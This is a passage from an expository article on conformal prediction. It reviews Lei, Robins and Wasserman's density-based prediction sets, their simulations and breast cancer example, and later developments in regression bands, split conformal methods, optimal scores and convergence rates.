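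A small volume does not by itself mean a small loss. An empty set has no volume at all, but its loss is the entire volume of the oracle set. Lemma 4.2 connects the two quantities for valid sets. Let E(C) be the excess volume, μ(C) − μ(C*). It is never greater than R(C). If C has finite-sample validity, γ = 1 and the data lie in a bounded region, then

average of R(C) ≤ c √(average of E(C))

for some constant c.

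The square root appears because a valid set can have a misplaced boundary and still be only slightly larger than the smallest one. Shifting the normal interval by 0.1 removes a strip at one end and adds a strip of nearly equal density at the other. Lengthening the shifted interval by about 0.016 restores 90 percent coverage, so the excess volume is about 0.016, while the loss is about 0.2.

The lemma is too weak to show that the selected bandwidth achieves the rate in Theorem 3.4. Even if the excess volume shrank with exponent 1/3, the lemma would give an exponent of only 1/6 for the loss. Lei and colleagues leave open whether the selected set achieves the minimax rate.

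Lei, Robins and Wasserman also did not prove that their rule finds nearly the smallest set among the candidates. *Finite-sample Efficient Conformal Prediction*, by Yang and Kuchibhotla (2021), pointed this out, generalized the rule and proved such results for split conformal prediction. One of its methods fits every candidate on the first part of the data, calibrates them all on the second and returns the smallest set. Coverage may fall short of the target, though not by much if the second part is large. With 100 candidates and 1,000 observations in the second part, the paper's bound allows a shortfall of about 6 percentage points. The other method recalibrates the selected candidate on a third part, which restores the target coverage. The resulting set is close in volume to the smallest candidate if the scores and volumes vary smoothly enough. These results compare the selected set with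 the other candidates, not with the oracle set, so the question about the loss remains.

### Simulations

Lei and colleagues tested the method on three artificial distributions, each with two components. The first is a pair of elongated normal clouds in the plane, at right angles to each other, so the oracle set is L-shaped. The second has a similar layout but uses double exponential distributions, which have heavier tails. The third adds an independent normal coordinate to the first. They set the target coverage at 90 percent, used sample sizes of 100, 200 and 1,000, and repeated each experiment 100 times.

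Lei, Robins and Wasserman compared the conformal set with L−, L+ and a 2009 method by Zhao and Saligrama. Zhao and Saligrama's method ranks points by the distance to their k-th nearest neighbour, with k = 6 here, and has no finite-sample guarantee. Each cell of the table gives average coverage followed by average volume (area in the first two designs).

| Design and oracle volume | n | Conformal set | L− | L+ | Nearest neighbour |
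|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 2D (28) | 100 | 0.886; 35.6 | 0.861; 29.8 | 0.907; 36.2 | 0.853; 28.1 |
| | 200 | 0.897; 34.3 | 0.882; 34.1 | 0.900; 36.9 | 0.867; 28.2 |
| | 1,000 | 0.900; 31.1 | 0.896; 32.2 | 0.907; 34.1 | 0.881; 28.0 |
| Double exponential, 2D (55) | 100 | 0.895; 77.7 | 0.864; 66.5 | 0.893; 86.1 | 0.871; 58.2 |
| | 200 | 0.916; 76.6 | 0.897; 71.7 | 0.912; 78.2 | 0.892; 60.2 |
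| | 1,000 | 0.91; 62.3 | 0.90; 58.3 | 0.92; 65.0 | 0.897; 55.2 |
| Normal, 3D (62) | 100 | 0.917; 109 | 0.875; 109 | 0.892; 118 | 0.869; 75 |
| | 200 | 0.902; 89 | 0.880; 98 | 0.898; 109 | 0.872; 69 |
| | 1,000 | 0.900; 74 | 0.889; 81 | 0.916; 96 | 0.879; 64 |

L− is sometimes larger than the conformal set. The sandwich lemma guarantees that L− lies inside the conformal set only when both use the same data and bandwidth. Here, L− used the bandwidth selected for L+, while the conformal set had its own bandwidth and its own split of the data.

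The conformal set's coverage is mostly close to 90 percent, but in the first design with 100 observations it is 0.886 ± 0.005. The paper labels the ± figures as standard deviations, but coverage should vary by about 0.04 from one sample of this size to another, so 0.005 looks like the standard error of the average over 100 repetitions. If so, the result is nearly three standard errors below 0.9. The coverage guarantee holds at every sample size, so a shortfall is not expected at n = 100. Lei and colleagues call the coverage excellent and do not explain this figure.

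L−'s coverage is well below the target in small samples, between 0.861 and 0.875 at n = 100. L+ has higher coverage than L− in every row, which supports using the lower cutoff.

With 100 observations, the conformal set is 27 percent larger than the oracle set in the first design, 41 percent larger in the second and 76 percent larger in the third. With 1,000 observations, these figures fall to 11, 13 and 19 percent. Lei and colleagues attribute the excess to the difficulty of estimating densities in several dimensions and suggest trying other scores, including nearest-neighbour distance.

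The nearest-neighbour sets are much closer to the oracle set in volume, partly because their coverage is below 90 percent in every row. In the first design with 1,000 observations, they cover 88.1 percent. The smallest set with that coverage has an area of roughly 26, compared with 28 for 90 percent coverage. Their area of 28.0 is about 8 percent above the minimum for their coverage, while the conformal set is 11 percent above its own. Raising k to 20 increased the coverage, but not to 90 percent.

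The simulations are a weak test of the convergence rate. In the 2011 version, Lei and colleagues noted that the conformal set's excess area in the first design fell from about 6 to 3 as n rose from 200 to 1,000, and said this agreed with a predicted ratio of 1.9. They calculated that ratio with an exponent of 1/2, but for the values they stated, β = γ = 1 and d = 2, the theorem's exponent is 1/4 and the ratio is 1.4. The theorem gives an upper bound, so a faster fall does not contradict it, but the simulations measured excess area, which can shrink faster than the loss in the theorem. The two components also move apart as n grows, so the designs differ slightly between sample sizes.

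In a typical sample of 200 from the first design, the area of the conformal set changed little over a wide range of bandwidths. The bandwidth that minimized the area of L+ was also close to the best one for the conformal set, so a user can save time by choosing the bandwidth with L+.

### Breast cancer data

Lei and colleagues also applied the method to the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which record nine features for 699 patients, 458 with benign tumours and 241 with malignant ones. They wanted to build a prediction set from benign cases alone and flag any case outside it as possibly malignant. They first reduced the features to two by principal components analysis, which finds the combinations of features that vary most. With β = 2 and γ = 1, halving the loss requires about 90 times as much data in nine dimensions and 8 times as much in two.

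In each of 100 repetitions, Lei, Robins and Wasserman randomly chose 100 benign cases for testing and built a 95 percent prediction set from the other 358, using a bandwidth of 0.8.

| | Conformal set | L− | L+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign test cases inside | 95.1% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| Malignant cases inside | 1.4% | 0.4% | 4.2% |

On average, the conformal set wrongly included three or four of the 241 malignant cases, L− included about one, and L+ included about ten. All three sets covered close to 95 percent of benign cases, so the finite-sample correction made little practical difference here. The coverage guarantee applies only to benign cases. Few malignant cases fell inside the sets because the two retained components separate the groups well, and the same method could wrongly include many more on data with more overlap.

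## How the paper changed conformal prediction in statistics

### Who brought the method to statisticians

In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) credit Lei, Wasserman and colleagues with popularizing conformal prediction in the United States. They report that Vovk remembers Wasserman's involvement as a landmark in the field's history. They also write that the group introduced the method to thousands of researchers, including Angelopoulos and Bates, and that Rina Barber, Emmanuel Candès, Aaditya Ramdas and Ryan Tibshirani went on to extend it.

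Angelopoulos and Bates credit five works, including the 2013 paper and its 2011 preprint. They single out only one, a 2018 paper on regression by Lei, Wasserman and three co-authors, which they call "a seminal work".

Conformal prediction had appeared in a statistics journal before the 2013 paper. Vovk, Ilia Nouretdinov and Gammerman published a paper on linear regression in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2009, two years before Lei, Robins and Wasserman posted their first version. The 2013 paper added a theory of how large conformal prediction sets are. In *Distribution-free prediction bands for non-parametric regression*, Lei and Wasserman (2014) describe the 2009 paper as the only earlier work they knew of with finite-sample coverage in regression, and add that it did not address efficiency. After 2013, statisticians could judge a conformal set as they judge any estimator, by how far it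 is from the best possible answer and how fast that distance shrinks as the sample grows.

Wider adoption came later. Tibshirani and colleagues, writing in August 2026, date the surge of interest to "the last ten or so years", or since about 2016, when the regression paper first appeared as a preprint. The 2013 method was also hard to apply widely because it didn't use covariates (known features of the new case) and relied on a density estimate that needs enormous samples in more than a few dimensions. The 2013 paper gave the field a standard for judging the size of prediction sets, but the later papers probably brought in most of the users. Much of this testimony comes from people close to the group, including Tibshirani, who co-wrote the regression paper. Vovk's remark carries more weight because he had the strongest rival claim to the credit.

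### Bands from density estimates

In regression, each observation is a pair (X, Y), and the statistician sees the new X before predicting the new Y. A prediction band gives a set C(x) of likely responses for every covariate value x. The 2013 method yields a band directly when the statistician builds a prediction set for the pair and takes its slice at the observed x. The slice contains the new response exactly when the set contains the new pair, so the band has the same coverage guarantee as the set.

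Lei and Wasserman showed why slicing a joint prediction set at x isn't a good enough way to predict Y. Let X and Y be independent standard normal variables. The smallest set that contains the pair with 90 percent probability is a disc of radius 2.15. At x = 0, its slice runs from −2.15 to 2.15 and contains Y 97 percent of the time. At x = 2, the slice contains Y only 56 percent of the time, and when x is beyond ±2.15 the slice is empty. Since X and Y are independent, the sensible 90 percent band runs from −1.645 to 1.645 at every x.

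A natural remedy is to require conditional coverage:

P(Y ∈ C(x) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x and every distribution.

Without assumptions, however, this requirement makes useful bands impossible wherever the covariate is continuous. Suppose a method meets it at 90 percent. Take a strip of covariate values around some x₀, so narrow that it has probability 1/100,000, and change the distribution inside the strip so that the response is uniform between −B and B. To cover 90 percent of these responses, the method's set at x₀ must include, on average, at least 1.8B of the interval's 2B length. But a sample of 1,000 misses the strip 99 percent of the time, and samples that miss it are equally likely under the original distribution. The other 1 percent of samples can contribute at most 0.02B to the average. Under the original distribution, the set at x₀ must then have an average length of at least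 1.78B. Since B can be as large as we like, the average length is infinite.

Lei and Wasserman proved a version of this result in which the band's length has no upper limit in any neighbourhood of x₀. Vovk proved a parallel result in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012). Tibshirani and colleagues have since derived the infinite average length from classical testing theory, along with a version for bounded responses. If the response must lie between 0 and 100, a 90 percent set must average at least 90 units in length. A method that ignores the data can match that minimum by returning the whole range nine times in ten and an empty set otherwise.

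Lei and Wasserman settled for a weaker guarantee, local validity. They divided the covariate space into bins and applied the density method separately to the responses in each bin. The resulting prediction band covers the response with probability at least 1 − α within every bin, for every distribution and sample size. If the distribution is smooth, coverage at each x also approaches the target as the bins shrink and the sample grows.

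The bin width w and the bandwidth h now both have to shrink. If the conditional density changes at a bounded rate in x and has smoothness β in y, the bins add an error of order w and the bumps an error of order h^β. With d covariates, a bin holds about nwᵈ observations, so the random error is of order √(log n/(nwᵈh)). Setting the three equal gives

(log n/n)^(β/(β(d+2)+1)).

When γ = 1, this is the rate at which the worst loss over all x shrinks. With β = 2 and one covariate, the exponent is 2/7, so halving the loss takes about 11 times as much data. With five covariates, it takes about 180 times as much. Lei and Wasserman also proved a matching lower bound for γ = 1, where the 2013 paper had relied on a comparison with other work.

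Lei and Wasserman tried their local band on artificial data whose response follows one curve at low x and splits into two branches at higher x. With 1,000 observations and ten bins, the band separated the branches and had close to 90 percent coverage throughout. A band from one global ranking had a smaller total area, but it covered too much at low x and too little at high x. Quantile regression, which estimates the lower and upper limits of the response directly, could give only one interval at each x, and its bands were larger on average than the conformal ones. Lei and Wasserman warned that their bands do not suit regression with many covariates.

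### Any regression method as the score

Lei, G'Sell and colleagues removed that restriction in the 2018 regression paper by dropping the density estimate. The user can choose any regression method that ignores the order of the data, such as least squares or the lasso (a linear method that sets many coefficients to zero). The score is the absolute residual, the distance between a response and its fitted value, so a large score now means a poor fit. A bad model gives wide intervals, but they still meet the coverage target.

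The paper compares two ways of doing this. Full conformal prediction follows the 2013 recipe and refits the model for every trial value of the new response. With 100 trial values at each of 1,000 new points, that means 100,000 fits. The split version needs only one:

1. Divide the data at random into two halves.
2. Fit the model on the first half.
3. Compute the absolute residuals on the second half and sort them.
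4. Take the k-th smallest residual, where k is (n/2 + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, and add and subtract it from the fitted value at each new x.

With 200 observations and α = 0.1, the half-width is the 91st smallest of 100 residuals. Both versions have coverage of at least 1 − α. When the residuals have no ties, coverage of the split version is also at most 1 − α + 2/(n + 2). The split version fits the model to only half the data, which can make its intervals wider. To reduce the randomness that comes from the choice of split, Lei, G'Sell and colleagues considered intersecting the intervals from N splits, each with error rate α/N, but they proved that under fairly general conditions the result is wider than the interval from one split.

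Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman introduced split conformal prediction in 2002, and Lei, G'Sell and colleagues later presented it as a simple and powerful method that others seemed to have overlooked. They also released an R package that implements all their procedures. The split version needs only a fitted model's predictions, so users can apply it to a neural network or any other machine-learning model without changing the model. Angelopoulos and Bates call it the most widely used form of conformal prediction.

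The 2018 paper also compared prediction sets with an oracle's, as the 2013 paper had, but it used two oracles. One knows the true regression function and the distribution of the noise. The other uses the fitted model but knows how its residuals are distributed. If the model is stable, meaning that a fresh sample would give nearly the same fit, conformal intervals approach the second oracle's in length even when the model is wrong. If the fitted model also approaches the true regression function, they approach the first oracle's in both length and position. The lengths of the two oracle intervals differ by at most a constant times the model's mean squared error, so a moderately inaccurate model makes the intervals only slightly longer.

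These results assume that the noise has the same distribution at every x, is symmetric and has a density that never increases with distance from zero. The smallest set is then an interval centred on the regression function. When the assumption fails, the residual score can give sets much larger than necessary. In the earlier example with two normal peaks, it gives a single interval across both peaks even if the mean is known exactly. That interval is nearly twice as long as the combined length of the two intervals that the density score can approach. The 2018 method is much easier to use than the 2013 one, but it cannot leave out a gap between peaks.

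### The best score when the density is known

The result by Tibshirani and colleagues that density is the best score extends to problems with covariates, where the best score is 1/p(y | x), the reciprocal of the conditional density. A high score again means a poor fit. Peter Hoff in 2023 and Nick Koning and Sam van Meer in 2025 had already published closely related results. Tibshirani and colleagues gave a shorter proof using Neyman–Pearson theory, the classical theory of most powerful tests.

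Suppose first that all responses lie in a region of volume V. If a point drawn uniformly from that region replaces the next response, the prediction set contains it with probability equal to the set's average volume divided by V. A set with a smaller average volume therefore excludes a uniform draw more often, but it must still exclude a genuine response at most a share α of the time. If a test rejects the points outside the set, finding the set with the smallest average volume is the same problem as finding the most powerful test against uniform draws.

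By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, such a test should reject where the data are most probable under the alternative relative to the null hypothesis. Given the n + 1 pairs without their order, each is equally likely to have come last if the pairs are exchangeable. If the last response was instead a uniform draw, the probability that a given pair came last is proportional to its value of 1/p(y | x), so pairs with unusual responses are more likely to be last. The best test therefore rejects when 1/p(y | x) is high for the last pair. A further argument extends the result to unbounded responses.

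Without covariates, this score gives the same set as the 2013 score would with a perfect density estimate. This supports the choice of score at every sample size, while the 2013 theorem shows what happens when the density has to be estimated.

The optimal conformal set still differs from the oracle set. A method that must be valid for every distribution has to take its cutoff from the ranks of the sample, even if its user knows p, so the cutoff varies from sample to sample. With nine observations and a target of 95 percent, nearly half of the optimal sets are the whole space. The convergence rates in the 2013 paper describe how this gap and the error of the density estimate disappear together as n grows.

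With covariates, minimizing the average size of prediction sets also conflicts with equal coverage at every x. Suppose X takes two values with equal probability, and the response is normal with standard deviation 1 at the first and 3 at the second. Intervals with 90 percent coverage at both values have an average length of 6.58. Using one density cutoff for both reduces the average to 6.27, but coverage becomes 96 percent where the noise is low and 84 percent where it is high. Shortening an interval saves more length per additional missed response where the density is low, so the method with the smallest average length allows more misses there.

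### Volume guarantees for arbitrary distributions

In *Volume Optimality in Conformal Prediction with Structured Prediction Sets* (2025), Gao, Shan and colleagues proved that no method can extend the 2013 paper's volume guarantee from smooth distributions to all distributions, except in a trivial sense.

The difficulty arises, for example, when the data are uniform on a million tiny intervals scattered at random between 0 and 1, with a total length of 0.001. The oracle set for 90 percent coverage has a length of 0.0009. In a sample of 100, however, two observations fall in the same tiny interval only about 0.5 percent of the time. Otherwise the sample looks like one from the uniform distribution on all of 0 to 1. A method that is valid for that uniform distribution needs an average length of at least 0.9 under it, so its average length for the scattered distribution will be nearly the same,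 about a thousand times the minimum.

Assumption A1 limits how quickly the density can change, which excludes this case from the 2013 theorem. Gao, Shan and colleagues restricted the prediction sets instead of the distribution. For a k chosen by the user, their algorithm gives a set close in size to the smallest union of k intervals with the required coverage, whatever the distribution. In the example, the smallest such union of two or three intervals is about 0.9 long, so a single interval of that length is nearly optimal within the restricted class. The 2013 theorem uses a more ambitious benchmark, the smallest set of any shape, but requires assumptions about smoothness.

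### Coverage and shape at each covariate value

Ohn, writing in November 2026, returned to density-based sets with covariates and asked how fast they can approach the smallest set with coverage 1 − α at each x. His starting point is an exact formula. If t is the density at the edge of the oracle set at x, then

excess volume = (coverage − (1 − α))/t + excess mass.

The excess mass is the integral of |p − t|/t over the region where the set and the oracle set differ. It is zero only if the two sets agree, apart from places where the density equals t, and a misplaced point contributes more the further its density is from this cutoff. The shifted normal interval discussed earlier has the same length as the oracle set, so its excess volume is zero, but its coverage is about 0.17 percentage points too low. Dividing that shortfall by t = 0.103 gives an excess mass of 0.016.

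The two parts, coverage error and excess mass, have different minimax rates. Suppose the conditional density has smoothness β ≥ 1 in x and y together, with d_X covariates and a response of dimension d_Y. Up to logarithmic factors, the best rate for the coverage error has exponent β/(2β + d_X), as in ordinary regression on the covariates. For the excess mass, the exponent is 2β/(2β + d_X + d_Y), twice that of density estimation. Ohn had to limit the coverage bound to methods whose prediction sets have volume not much larger than the oracle's. Otherwise a user could divide the response space into tiny boxes and include 90 percent of each, which gives almost exact coverage without any data.

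The usual split method fits a conditional density to the first part of the data and scores each response by the total estimated probability of all responses with higher density. It then uses the second part to choose one cutoff for the scores. If the density estimate is biased, the error in the estimated probabilities usually varies with the covariates. A single cutoff corrects only the average error, so coverage is too high at some covariate values and too low at others. Ohn proved that the resulting coverage error can shrink only at the slower rate of density estimation. The table gives the exponents for β = 2, one covariate and a one-dimensional response.

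| Quantity | Exponent | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage error, best possible | 2/5 | 5.7 times as much |
| Coverage error, single cutoff | 1/3 | 8 times |
| Excess mass, best possible | 2/3 | 2.8 times |

The gap in coverage widens as the number of response dimensions increases. With a three-dimensional response, the single cutoff's exponent falls to 1/4, while the best possible exponent stays at 2/5. Halving the single cutoff's error then requires 16 times as much data.

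Ohn's remedy adds a regression step. The density estimate supplies a family of candidate sets at x, and a second part of the data is used to estimate how often responses at nearby covariate values fall in each one. This estimated coverage becomes the score, which is calibrated on a third part of the data. The coverage error then shrinks at the regression rate even if the density estimate is wrong. For example, fitting a normal density to a response with two peaks will give sets of the wrong shape, but the sets' coverage will still approach the target at every x.

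The 2013 method also uses a single cutoff, but Ohn's objection does not apply to it, because without covariates there is only one distribution to calibrate. Without covariates, his lower bounds for shape also reduce to the known bounds for density level sets, the kind Lei, Robins and Wasserman compared their rate with. Ohn's rates are faster than the one Lei and Wasserman proved optimal in 2014. For β = 2 and one covariate, his exponent for the region of disagreement is 1/3 and theirs is 2/7. The results are consistent because the 2014 class requires much less smoothness in x, so it includes harder distributions on which no method can reach the faster rate.
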